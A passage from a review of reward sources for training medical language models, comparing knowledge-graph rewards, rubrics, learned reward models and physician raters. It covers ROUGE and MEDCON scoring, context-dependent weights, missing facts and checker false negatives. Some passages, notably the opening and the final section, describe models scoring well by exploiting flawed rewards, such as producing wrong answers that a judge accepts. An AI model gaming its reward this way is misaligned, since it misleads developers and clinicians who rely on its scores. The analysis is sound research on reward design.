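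The labels test less than the aim suggests because no physician judged whether a path made sense for the patient. A path could reach the right diagnosis through an irrelevant link and still count as valid. A model could therefore do well by guessing the diagnosis and choosing the path that ends there.

In the main test, the model read a note and ten paths and had to pick the one valid path. Khatwani and colleagues scored its output with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the correct path on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained three open models with several methods, including GRPO with a reward of 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise. They then asked the models that judged paths best to list patients' diagnoses from new notes, and scored the lists with ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. They also tested with 251 diagnosis questions from MedQA.

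| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path judging, untrained | 19.34 | 4.82 | 26.99 |
| Path judging, best method | 85.03 | 77.24 | 84.43 |
| Diagnosis, untrained | 21.10 | 5.73 | 22.50 |
| Diagnosis, by the best path judge | 12.98 | 15.93 | 22.17 |
| Diagnosis, trained directly on diagnosis | 22.71 | 22.19 | 20.74 |
| MedQA, untrained | 63.74% | 44.22% | 31.08% |
| MedQA, best path-trained version | 64.90% | 56.97% | 43.42% |
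| MedQA, trained directly on MedQA | 63.34% | 50.59% | 50.59% |

After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B became excellent at judging paths, but its diagnosis score fell well below the untrained model's. Qwen3-8B's diagnosis score rose from a very low start, though training directly on diagnosis raised it further. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.16 points, or about three more correct answers. The other two models each gained about 30 correct answers, but Gemma-7B did better still when trained on MedQA itself.

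Even path judging was sensitive to the task format. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to choose among ten paths by supervised fine-tuning, its score for choosing between two fell from 78.78 to 33.98. A model that had learned to match paths to patients should have found two options easier. Fine-tuning and GRPO together brought Qwen2.5-7B to 85.03 but left Gemma-7B at 17.70, below its starting score. Some of the low scores reflect strict word matching, which penalizes correct synonyms.

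Khatwani and colleagues still see promise in GRPO. They write in their discussion that the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B did best when a language model scored summaries against a clinical quality rubric. But the trained Qwen2.5-7B in their table of rubric scores was made without GRPO, by averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models. It scored 2.79 on average, compared with 2.68 for the untrained model, while the path-trained versions of the other two models scored lower than before training. The published results therefore don't support crediting GRPO with the improvement.

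Kansal and Jha attribute the weak transfer to the lack of a curriculum that teaches models to combine facts, and say their own method overcomes it. But they tested that method on questions generated from the graph, not on patients' notes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The study also does not show whether a path judge would be a useful source of reward. Khatwani and colleagues had the judges diagnose patients but never used the judges' verdicts to train another model, and a good judge need not be a good diagnostician. A direct test of context sensitivity would be to change one finding in a note and see whether the judge's verdict on the path changes.

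### Counting shared medical concepts

Researchers who evaluate clinical summaries often use a simpler measure based on UMLS. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a collection of doctor–patient conversations and the resulting notes, describes one called MEDCON. A program finds the UMLS concepts in a generated note and in a reference note by matching strings of text, then compares the two sets. The score is F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

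- precision = shared concepts / concepts in the generated note
- recall = shared concepts / concepts in the reference note

*DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with patients leaving hospital, uses a similar score to measure factual accuracy. The reference note supplies the facts of the case, and UMLS supplies only the vocabulary. The score can still miss what the note says about a concept. "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" both contain the concept pneumonia, so a summary that reverses the finding can get a perfect score.

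*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) compared MEDCON and three other automatic measures with the judgments of ten physicians. The physicians read pairs of summaries, one by GPT-4 and one by a medical expert, and judged blind which was more complete, correct and concise. MEDCON correlated more strongly with their judgments of correctness than measures of word overlap did, but the correlations were only about 0.2.

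MEDCON measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the expert's. To get this figure, Van Veen and colleagues correlated that similarity with how strongly physicians preferred one summary over the other, regardless of which one. Physicians tended to have somewhat stronger preferences when the two summaries shared fewer concepts. The figure doesn't show which summary they preferred, so it isn't evidence that summaries with higher MEDCON scores were even slightly better.

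The physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in only 19%. The experts had also invented information in 12% of samples, compared with 5% for GPT-4. A reward for matching the experts' concepts would penalize a model for departing from them, even when it improved on the experts' summaries.

In one case, an expert's list of a patient's problems included a urinary tract infection that the patient's notes didn't mention. Suppose such a list has five problems, one of them invented. A summary with only the four real problems would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, while a summary that included all five would have an F1 of 1. Human review didn't fully solve the problem in the real case either, because the physician who compared the two summaries noticed the invented infection but assumed that the model had made it up.

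## Can it weigh one good against another?

A knowledge graph can record that an anticoagulant lowers the risk of stroke and raises the risk of bleeding for the 84-year-old woman with the recent bleeding ulcer. Whether she should take the drug also depends on how much extra risk of bleeding is worth accepting to avoid a stroke. Raters also make this kind of judgment when they choose between a clear answer and a more cautious one, or between a cheap treatment and the one the patient wants.

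The graphs in the main reward studies contain almost no information about how to weigh one good against another. Every triple in RLKGF's graph links a disease to a symptom it causes. Kansal and Jha's graph has relations such as "may treat" and "may contraindicate", but doesn't record how serious a contraindication is. Yet their question about the 17-year-old with bone cancer asks which factor deserves the "MOST consideration". The graph path supplies a possible contraindication in pregnancy. The language model that wrote the question supplied the judgment that this matters more than, say, worsening nerve damage from chemotherapy.

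### Priorities set by constants

A reward is a single number, so if it measures several things, its designers have to decide how much each one counts. In RLKGF, µ sets the balance between the semantic score and the path score, and Yan and colleagues don't report the value they chose. Both scores measure how well a disease fits the symptoms, so µ doesn't weigh one good against another. The more important choice was to score only the disease that the model names, which gives no weight to clarity, caution or the patient's wishes.

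Kansal and Jha's constants weigh one good against another, since the reward for naming every entity on a path can be slightly higher than the reward for being right. Their unsuccessful "thinking quality" reward gave half its weight to reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% to words such as "therefore" and 20% to numbered lists.

Giving every criterion equal weight is still a choice about how much each one matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that under equal weights, several minor criteria about style can together outweigh factual correctness, and overlapping criteria reward the same point more than once. Weights fitted to data also depend on someone's priorities. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to replies whose quality ranking they already knew, so the priorities came from whoever decided that ranking.

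### Why fixed weights can fail

Suppose a parent asks what to do if a child with a peanut allergy eats a peanut and struggles to breathe. In one conversation this is happening now, and in the other the parent is planning ahead at a routine visit. Answer A is a two-sentence instruction to inject adrenaline and call an ambulance. Answer B includes the same instruction in a page about doses, storage and follow-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 1 for accuracy, 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for completeness, while B scores 1, 0.3 and 0.9. The scores describe the text, so they are the same in both conversations, but clinicians prefer A in the emergency and B at the visit.

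A reward with fixed weights calculates:

total = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × completeness

Subtracting B's total from A's gives A's lead:

lead = 0.6w₂ − 0.6w₃

A ranks first in the emergency only if the lead is positive, which requires w₂ to be greater than w₃. Ranking B first at the visit requires w₂ to be less than w₃, so no fixed weights can produce both rankings.

More criteria wouldn't help if each answer still had the same scores in both conversations. Each answer's total would also stay the same, and A's lead can't be both positive and negative. A more complicated formula would fail for the same reason, unless it also took the situation into account. Weights that vary with the situation solve the problem:

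| Situation | Weights (accuracy, brevity, completeness) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Routine visit | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

A designer could instead keep the weights fixed and change a criterion to "as brief as the situation requires". The scores would then differ between the conversations, but the grader would be doing the weighing. A separate rubric for each question can also avoid the problem, since each rubric has its own weights. The proof matters most for a single formula applied to every question.

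Weighted sums are also limited within one situation. Suppose one answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for completeness, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. With any positive weights, one of the first two answers will score higher than the compromise, even if clinicians would prefer the compromise. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, address this type of problem by adjusting the weights during training. They report better tradeoffs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights.

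The proof doesn't show how often preferences reverse in practice. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a language model chose for each task. The fixed weights did 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety for all three models tested, with little difference in usefulness. The right priorities may have varied little between those tasks, or the language model may have been poor at choosing weights. Medicine might differ, but finding out would require a similar comparison on medical questions.

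### Who sets the weights

Weights that vary with the situation can be set by a model or checked by people. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) uses a network to set the weights based on the question, so that safety counts for more when a question could easily lead to a harmful answer. For *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o assigned weights to each question's criteria before training. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians review each case's rubric and flag incorrect weights until they are satisfied with the rubric.

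Different physicians might set quite different weights. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (2018), Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues sent 28 Irish general practitioners 34 versions of a fictional patient with back pain. The versions differed in mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. The doctors rated each case's severity and the patient's risk of becoming disabled. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much weight each doctor gave each factor, out of a total of 100.

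When doctors judged severity, the weight they put on current pain ranged from 3 to 98. Half of them gave pain the most weight, and none gave motivation the most. When they judged future disability, 39% gave motivation the most weight. The doctor who put 98 on pain for severity put only 22 on it for future disability, so the same doctor can need different weights for different questions. However, these weights show how doctors interpret evidence, not how they trade one good against another.

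The distinction matters because outcomes can show which weights predict best, but not how much a patient should fear a stroke. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared nurses' weights with those in a statistical model of patients' actual risk. On written cases, the nurses relied too much on heart rate and temperature and too little on breathing rate and blood pressure.

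Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied disagreements about values more directly. They gave 25 physicians 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians. The researchers recorded whether each option promoted or violated four values: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm and justice. They then estimated the weights that best explained each physician's choices:

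log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum of (weight of each value × difference between the options on that value)

For example, suppose treatment promotes benefit but violates the principle of avoiding harm, and waiting is neutral on both. With weights of 1.0 on benefit and 0.4 on avoiding harm, the log-odds of choosing treatment are 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the physician would choose it about 65% of the time.

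The physicians as a group gave more weight to autonomy than to justice or avoiding harm. Only 11 of the 25 had individual priorities that the test could distinguish from equal weights, partly because each physician made only 50 choices. The researchers designed the cases to create conflicts between values, so the results don't show how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

Language models were much more consistent. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases, and their answers didn't vary more on cases that divided physicians. Most models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians'. But one widely used model would apply the same priorities to every patient, while patients who see another doctor may get a different judgment. The same concern applies to a reward used to train such a model.

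Physicians' priorities may also differ from their patients'. *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 152 patients with atrial fibrillation and 164 physicians. The patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, while the physicians considered the two equally important.

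Suppose an anticoagulant would prevent two disabling strokes a year among 100 patients like the 84-year-old woman but cause three such bleeds. If we use the survey's ratios as weights, the patients' priorities favor the drug, since 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 is more than 3, while the physicians' priorities favor withholding it, since 2 is less than 3. A physician-written rubric could therefore be factually accurate and still reward the answer that most patients would reject.

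The figures are uncertain. Patients in Okumura and colleagues' study considered a disabling stroke 16 times as important as a less serious bleed. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study in which Japanese patients would accept only a 2.2-point rise in the risk of such a bleed for a one-point cut in the risk of disabling stroke. US patients would accept a 6.3-point rise. The measures aren't identical, but the differences suggest the results depend on both the method and the people surveyed.

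### Tradeoffs in guidelines and decision analysis

Some medical knowledge bases could nevertheless contain priorities. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying years of life by a utility between 0 for death and 1 for full health. Five years at a utility of 0.9 count as 4.5 QALYs, more than the 4.2 for six years at 0.7. One way to measure utility is to ask people how much life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who would give up three years out of ten to be free of a condition values life with that condition at 0.7.

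The GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for writing medical guidelines, uses utilities to judge the size of benefits and harms. Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, explain its formulas. The boundary between a small effect and a moderate one is:

0.180 − 0.146 × (1 − utility)

For a blood clot in a deep vein, with a utility of 0.58, the boundary between a small and a moderate effect is 119 cases per 1,000 people. For bleeding inside the skull, with a utility of 0.12, it is 52. Preventing 70 clots per 1,000 people is then a small benefit, while causing 70 such bleeds is a moderate harm. A knowledge graph could store these utilities and a program could apply the formulas, so a graph reward could weigh tradeoffs in principle, though neither RLKGF nor Kansal and Jha's reward does this.

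Decision analysis can also avoid the fixed-weights proof, because it weights outcomes instead of features of an answer. Reading a full page takes the parent a minute, which could be fatal in the emergency but does no harm at the visit. A fixed, high weight on the child's survival could therefore favor A in the emergency and B at the visit. But this would require predicting the outcome of each answer in each situation, which takes much more than looking up facts.

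Suzumura and colleagues emphasize that the thresholds don't replace expert judgment. Each threshold applies to a single outcome, and someone still has to judge the overall balance. Writing a guideline also involves compromise between people with different priorities. Under the *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol*, which is for a surgical guideline, each panel member says how large a change in an outcome must be to matter to patients, and the panel uses the median.

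Developers can also use a guideline's conclusions as a reward without calculating anything from utilities. The American College of Radiology convenes experts to rate scans for particular clinical situations by weighing their diagnostic value against their risks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) used about 1,800 of these ratings to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They rewarded the model for giving the same rating as the experts, and rewarded it more if its reasoning resembled theirs.

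This raised macro-F1 by 18% over a baseline rewarded only for the right rating and format. The better model also received summaries of the relevant research, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. The study shows that a reward can be based on experts' tradeoffs without anyone judging new answers. But the researchers excluded cases on which the panel had not reached consensus, which are probably the hardest to weigh.

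### Visible weights and averaged raters

Advocates of explicit weights can reply that human ratings also contain priorities, which are harder to see. In Wu, Wu and colleagues' *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers to their own medical questions. They gave reasons for 153 of 1,571 preferences, citing depth and detail in about a third of those and accuracy in about a fifth. Accuracy may have come up less often because both answers were usually accurate. But bold text and lists also helped predict which models' answers clinicians preferred, and a reward model trained on these choices could learn to score formatting highly even though no one decided that it should.

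Published constants are easier to challenge than unpublished weights such as µ. Stephen and Jha could see that Kansal and Jha's formula gave credit for an answer's path even when the answer was wrong, and they removed that credit.

A learned reward model also imposes a compromise between its raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ for reasons the model can't see, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. In this voting method, an answer earns a point from each rater for every other answer that the rater ranks below it. Suppose raters rank three answers about the anticoagulant as follows:

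| Answer | Rank given by 60% of raters | Rank given by 40% of raters | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the drug | 1st | 3rd | 1.2 |
| Ask which risk worries her more | 2nd | 1st | 1.4 |
| Withhold the drug | 3rd | 2nd | 0.4 |

The reward model would give asking the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer starting the drug. That may be a good result here, but it comes from a voting rule that the developers may not know they are using. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that such averaging can erase rare but important preferences. Raters who understand the rule could also change the result by misreporting their choices.

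Learned reward models have an advantage over fixed formulas because their scores can depend on the question, so they can learn to favor brevity in an emergency. But *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) found that preference models sometimes ignored added context, though they improved greatly after training on examples in which a change of context reversed the preferred answer.

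A rubric could also reward an answer for asking about the patient's priorities, so that the rubric's author wouldn't have to weigh stroke against bleeding. But graders might not apply such a criterion consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians disagreed most often on the group of criteria about seeking context, in 30.0% of cases.

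## Can it recognise a correct answer it does not contain?

If a knowledge graph has no triple linking empagliflozin to heart failure, the score for a correct answer that recommends the drug depends on how we interpret the missing triple.

### Two readings of a missing fact

On the closed-world reading, anything a database leaves out is false. This makes sense for an airline's timetable, because the airline lists all its flights, so if the timetable shows no flight to Oslo on Tuesday, there isn't one. On the open-world reading, a missing fact is unknown, and a claim counts as false only if something in the database contradicts it. This suits medicine and biology better, since curators add facts gradually and nobody knows all of them.

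Graph rewards nevertheless tend to follow the closed-world reading, in which a missing fact counts as false, because an answer scores lower when the lookup finds no match. If a graph contains 60% of the relevant true facts, and correct answers are spread evenly over those facts, the reward will reject 40% of correct answers. The real share may be lower, because curators and language models both favor well-known facts. The wrongly rejected answers would then be mostly unusual ones.

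RLKGF is a partial exception, because a missing link lowers a disease's score but does not necessarily reduce it to zero. In the worked example of its random walk, rhinitis received a small share of the walk from fever even though the graph had no link between them.

A designer might respect the open-world reading by giving 1 for a supported answer, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0 for a contradicted one. Under GRPO this may achieve nothing. Suppose three answers name spironolactone, which the graph supports, and one names empagliflozin, which is unknown. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.217, so the empagliflozin answer gets an advantage of −1.73. It gets the same advantage with a score of 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The half mark helps only if the group also contains a contradicted answer. With scores of 1,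 1, 0.5 and 0, the unknown answer gets −0.30 instead of the −1 it would get if it scored 0. Leaving unknown answers out of the comparison or sending them to another judge would be safer.

A correct answer may not match the knowledge base because it uses different words, reaches a known conclusion by another route, or states a fact that the curators never recorded, perhaps because nobody had discovered it yet.

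### The same answer in other words

Khatwani and colleagues gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B a patient's note and an unfinished path through UMLS that began at "Elevated k" and passed through chronic kidney disease. Asked for the next entry, the model answered "Hyperkalemia", but the graph's entry was "K excess". K is the chemical symbol for potassium, and both terms mean too much of it in the blood, but they share no words, so the answer was marked wrong. This happened when scoring a test, but a training reward that compared text the same way would make the same mistake.

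UMLS already links such synonyms, so a program that compared concepts instead of strings should avoid many of these errors. Khatwani and colleagues recommend a similar approach that also treats equivalent relations as equal. Kansal and Jha's path reward also misses synonyms. If the path contains "pulmonary hypertension" and the model writes "high pressure in the lung's arteries", the published formula gives no credit for that entity.

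We have better figures for mathematics, where rule-based checkers compare a model's final answer with a key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o judge whether several models' answers matched the key. GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then measured the precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that were accepted) of three widely used checkers.

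Precision was 0.98 or higher for every checker, so almost everything they accepted was right. Recall was lower, especially on a fifth dataset that covers subjects such as physics and finance. These figures are for answers by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Checker | Recall, mathematics (average) | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
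| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In one example, the key gave an angle as π/4 and the checker rejected 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the key gave the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the checker rejected the standard formula for that number written out in full.

Some of these errors are programming faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

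Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for answers from strong reasoning models than for answers from weaker ones. They explain that only the strong models solve the most complex questions, whose answers the rules misjudge. The reward is therefore least reliable for the answers a model would learn the most from.

Neither work reports recall for medical answers. It would probably be closer to recall for general science than for mathematics, because a disease or drug can have several names and a treatment plan can rarely be expressed as a number.

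A language model can catch many of the false negatives. When Huang and colleagues passed the Hugging Face checker's rejections to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose, average recall in mathematics rose from 0.93 to 0.99, and precision stayed at about 0.99. A competent language model can also recognise, as a physician would, that hyperkalemia and excess potassium are the same thing. Differences in wording are therefore a weak reason to keep human raters, if the model's judgments stay reliable when another model is trained on them.

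### A known answer by another route

Kansal and Jha's reward compares the model's reasoning with one stored path, so it can undervalue a right answer that the model reaches in a different way. Before any penalty for repetition, a right answer that names none of the entities on the path gets 0.1, however sound its reasoning, while a wrong answer that names all of them gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Most right answers will name some of the entities, if only because the question mentions some. The table gives the reward for a right answer by the number of entities it names.

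| Path | None named | One named | Two named | All named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, two entities | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Two hops, three entities | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Three hops, four entities | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

A right answer that names at least two entities always scores higher than the wrong answer's 0.5, so the reversal should be rare. One right answer probably loses to another more often. In the question whose path runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis through pulmonary hypertension to nitric oxide, the right answer is sildenafil. A model could explain correctly that sildenafil blocks an enzyme called PDE5 and so relaxes the lung's arteries, without mentioning nitric oxide. That explanation would earn 1.2, while one that mentioned all three entities would earn 1.6. With only two answers per question, training would push against the PDE5 explanation at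 full strength if the two came up together.

Kansal and Jha write that the heavier penalty for wrong answers is meant to encourage "correct alternate paths". The penalty does push the model away from wrong answers, but the path reward gives an alternative path credit only for the entities it shares with the stored path, even if every step of the alternative is in the graph.

A program could instead accept any chain of recorded facts that connects the patient's findings to the answer. The lung-disease reward by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to this by crediting any claim that the graph supports. Accepting any chain risks more false positives, because large graphs connect most things to each other within a few steps. Dedhia and colleagues found that longer paths often ran through weak or meaningless relations.

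Rubrics can have the same fault. In the bicarbonate example from Gunjal and colleagues, one essential criterion is using a particular formula. An answer that recommends the right dose on other sound grounds, and meets every other criterion, would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. RLKGF avoids the problem by ignoring the reasoning. A physician could accept either explanation of sildenafil, but only after reading the reasoning, and raters who compare finished answers may not read it.

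### Facts the curators left out

For their main experiments, Yan and colleagues used a graph that contained every disease and symptom in the data. They also tested the method on the DXY cases with a Chinese medical knowledge graph that several of them had helped build for a separate paper. This graph contained 52.7% of the links between diseases and symptoms in DXY, and accuracy with it was 52.4%.

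| Disease | Share of links in the graph | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Allergic rhinitis | 62.5% | 88.9% |
| Pneumonia | 55.2% | 29.4% |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 40.9% | 55.0% |
| Pediatric diarrhea | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| All five | 52.7% | 52.4% |

Yan and colleagues don't say whether these accuracies are for the graph's own top choice or for a model trained on its scores. With the complete graph, the top choice was right in 82.5% of DXY cases, and Qwen2.5-3B reached 73.1% after training. Accuracy therefore fell by about 30 points if the figures are for the top choice, and by perhaps 21 if they are for a trained model. If 52.4% is the score of a trained Qwen2.5-3B, the incomplete graph was a worse source of reward than GPT-4o-mini, whose preferences brought that model to 65.4%. In that case, RLKGF's advantage over AI feedback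 may depend on having a graph made to fit the cases, which developers can't count on outside an experiment.

Yan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is lower for diseases with lower coverage. The overall pattern supports this, but there are large exceptions. The graph contains a larger share of the links for pneumonia than for hand, foot and mouth disease, yet accuracy on pneumonia is much lower. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 100 patients, or about 20 per disease, so chance could explain part of the difference.

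Which links are missing also matters. In the earlier worked example, pneumonia causes cough and fever, rhinitis causes only cough, and the patient has both symptoms. Pneumonia scores 0.294 and rhinitis 0.117. If the curators had left out "pneumonia – causes – fever", both diseases would link only to cough and their scores would be equal. If they had also left out pneumonia's link to cough, pneumonia would drop out of the patient's subgraph and the program could not score it. Pneumonia shares many symptoms with upper respiratory infection, so a few gaps could easily lead the program to choose the disease with better coverage. A rash on the hands and feet has fewer other possible causes, which might be why hand, foot and mouth disease did better with fewer links. Yan and colleagues don't list the missing links, so this can't be checked.

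A physician who knows that pneumonia causes fever would not make this error. But the fact is in any textbook, so adding it to the graph would fix the problem too. Gaps like these are as much a reason to improve the graphs as to use human raters.

### Experts and the gaps in protein databases

Filling the gaps is harder in biology, where much of the knowledge doesn't exist yet. *ProtNote* (Char, Corley and colleagues, 2025) reports that under 1% of known protein sequences have human-verified functions, and *BioReason-Pro* (Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 0.1% have experimentally validated annotations.

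BioReason-Pro is a language model that takes a protein's sequence and related data, predicts what the protein does and explains its reasoning. Fallahpour and colleagues first fine-tuned it on explanations written by GPT-5 for more than 130,000 proteins. They then trained it further to produce a second version, using a reward for matching the Gene Ontology terms on record for each protein. The reward combines precision and recall and gives more weight to rare, specific terms.

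The reward is closed-world, meaning it counts any term missing from the record as wrong. Suppose a protein has four terms on record, and the model predicts all four plus a fifth that is true but missing. Ignoring the weights, precision is 4/5, recall is 1 and their harmonic mean is 0.89. Leaving out the true fifth term would raise the score to 1.

Fallahpour and colleagues had 27 molecular biologists assess both versions on 162 randomly chosen proteins. The biologists didn't know which version had produced each prediction, and they could consult recent literature. They scored each prediction out of 10 and compared it with the curated entry in UniProt, the main public database of proteins, on a five-point scale from "significantly falls short" to "significantly exceeds". Separately, GPT-5.1 scored both versions' predictions against a reference that combined UniProt's summaries with other database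 records.

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | With the Gene Ontology reward |
|---|---|---|
| Match with recorded terms (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1's score | 7.65 | 8.03 |
| Biologists' score | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Biologists rated it equal to or better than UniProt | 79% | 73% |

The paper's abstract says that experts "preferred" the model's annotations in 79% of cases, and *BioReason-Pro*, an announcement from Arc Institute, which led the work, uses the same word. But the 79% includes ties, so the biologists preferred the model's annotations in fewer than 79% of cases unless there were no ties.

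The reward improved both measures that rely on curated records, but the biologists' ratings went down. A closed-world reward could have this effect by discouraging true details that the database lacks. The biologists' comments suggest that it discouraged false details too. Their main reason for preferring the fine-tuned version was its deeper account of mechanisms, while their main reason for preferring the version trained with the reward was that it made fewer fabricated claims. The fine-tuned version sometimes named the wrong enzyme or reversed the direction of a pathway. The gap between 79% and 73% could also be chance (p = 0.087), and *BioReason-Pro* acknowledges that 162 proteins are too few for fine comparisons.

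The study shows that experts often rate an account at least as highly as the curated entry, even when it departs from that entry, but not that the additional claims were true. The biologists may have preferred some explanations simply because they were longer and more fluent, much as the online workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were drawn to confident answers.

Independent laboratory studies do confirm one of BioReason-Pro's descriptions. Cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids and occasionally a 21st, selenocysteine, which a protein called eEFSec delivers. BioReason-Pro described eEFSec's defining function as recognising the molecule that carries selenocysteine. The Gene Ontology has no dedicated term for that function, so a reward that counts matching terms couldn't credit it, however complete the annotations were. A scorer that uses written descriptions could do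 better. ProtNote, a model by Char and colleagues, takes functions as free text and can predict some that were absent from its training data, though somebody must still describe the function first.

The fine-tuned version also named eEFSec's main partner, a protein called SBP2, with no interaction data in its prompt. Fallahpour and colleagues call this a de novo prediction and cite an experimental structure showing the two proteins working together. But researchers had published that structure in 2022 and other evidence for the partnership in 2000. The fact was missing from one kind of record, but the prediction was not a discovery, because the model may have learned it from text and a biologist could look it up.

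### New discoveries

Raters lose much of their advantage over the graph when an answer is new to everyone. In 2014, before the trials, most cardiologists would probably have marked empagliflozin wrong as a treatment for heart failure, and checking the answer against the graph would have given the same result.

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make this point more generally in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A rater who scores an answer before anyone has acted on it judges it without seeing the result. A model trained on such scores can't discover strategies better than those the raters can recognise. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences instead, so a health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep. People can still contribute by reporting what happened to them, such as whether a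 headache went away.

The argument applies at least as strongly to knowledge graphs, which consist of judgments that curators made before the model wrote its answer. But a human rater can also assess whether a new idea is plausible. A cardiologist in 2014 could have noticed that empagliflozin makes patients pass more salt and water, as some heart failure drugs do, and judged it worth testing as a heart failure treatment. A lookup can't distinguish a plausible new idea from nonsense, because neither has a matching triple in the graph.

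That sort of judgment has limits too. BioReason-Pro reports that for artificial proteins without recognisable parts, the model's predictions depended heavily on which organism the prompt named, so one sequence received different functions. A biologist would notice the inconsistency, but only an experiment could show which function, if any, was right. Difficulty also affects judges that work without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one such automated judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. People may do better or worse than this judge, but they too find it harder to check an answer they couldn't have produced.

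Measured outcomes have their own drawbacks. Large trials were needed to establish what empagliflozin does for heart failure, and training would take far too long if each answer needed its own trial. Convenient measurements such as heart rate can also improve while the patient gets no better. Measured outcomes are more practical where laboratories have already collected results in bulk, as they had for the biology model rbio1.

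Fallahpour and colleagues chose their test proteins in a way that suggests how to compare graphs with raters on discoveries. They trained on annotations made before November 2022 and tested on proteins that gained new experimental annotations between March 2023 and February 2024. A graph frozen in 2022 would have rejected many of the functions that experiments later confirmed. Researchers could have both a graph and a panel of experts score a set of predictions before the experiments are done, then check whose rejections the results overturn. None of the reward studies discussed so far has done this.

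## Does the score stay accurate when a model is trained to raise it?

Suppose scores based on a knowledge graph match a panel of physicians' judgments on 95 of 100 answers that a model wrote before training. If two of the other five are wrong answers scored as correct, training the model to raise its score may lead it to write answers like those two most of the time. Its scores would then rise but match the physicians' judgments less often, even though the graph hadn't changed.

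A judge can also become less accurate because the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Errors that occur at random

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies uses a simple model of these errors. Let ρ+ be the share of wrong answers that a reward source accepts, and ρ− the share of correct answers that it rejects. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones 0, a correct answer scores 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one scores ρ+. The difference is:

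J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Training depends on differences between scores, so J measures how much of the learning signal remains. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.) If errors occur at random, the model should learn more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learn nothing when J is 0, and get worse when J is negative.

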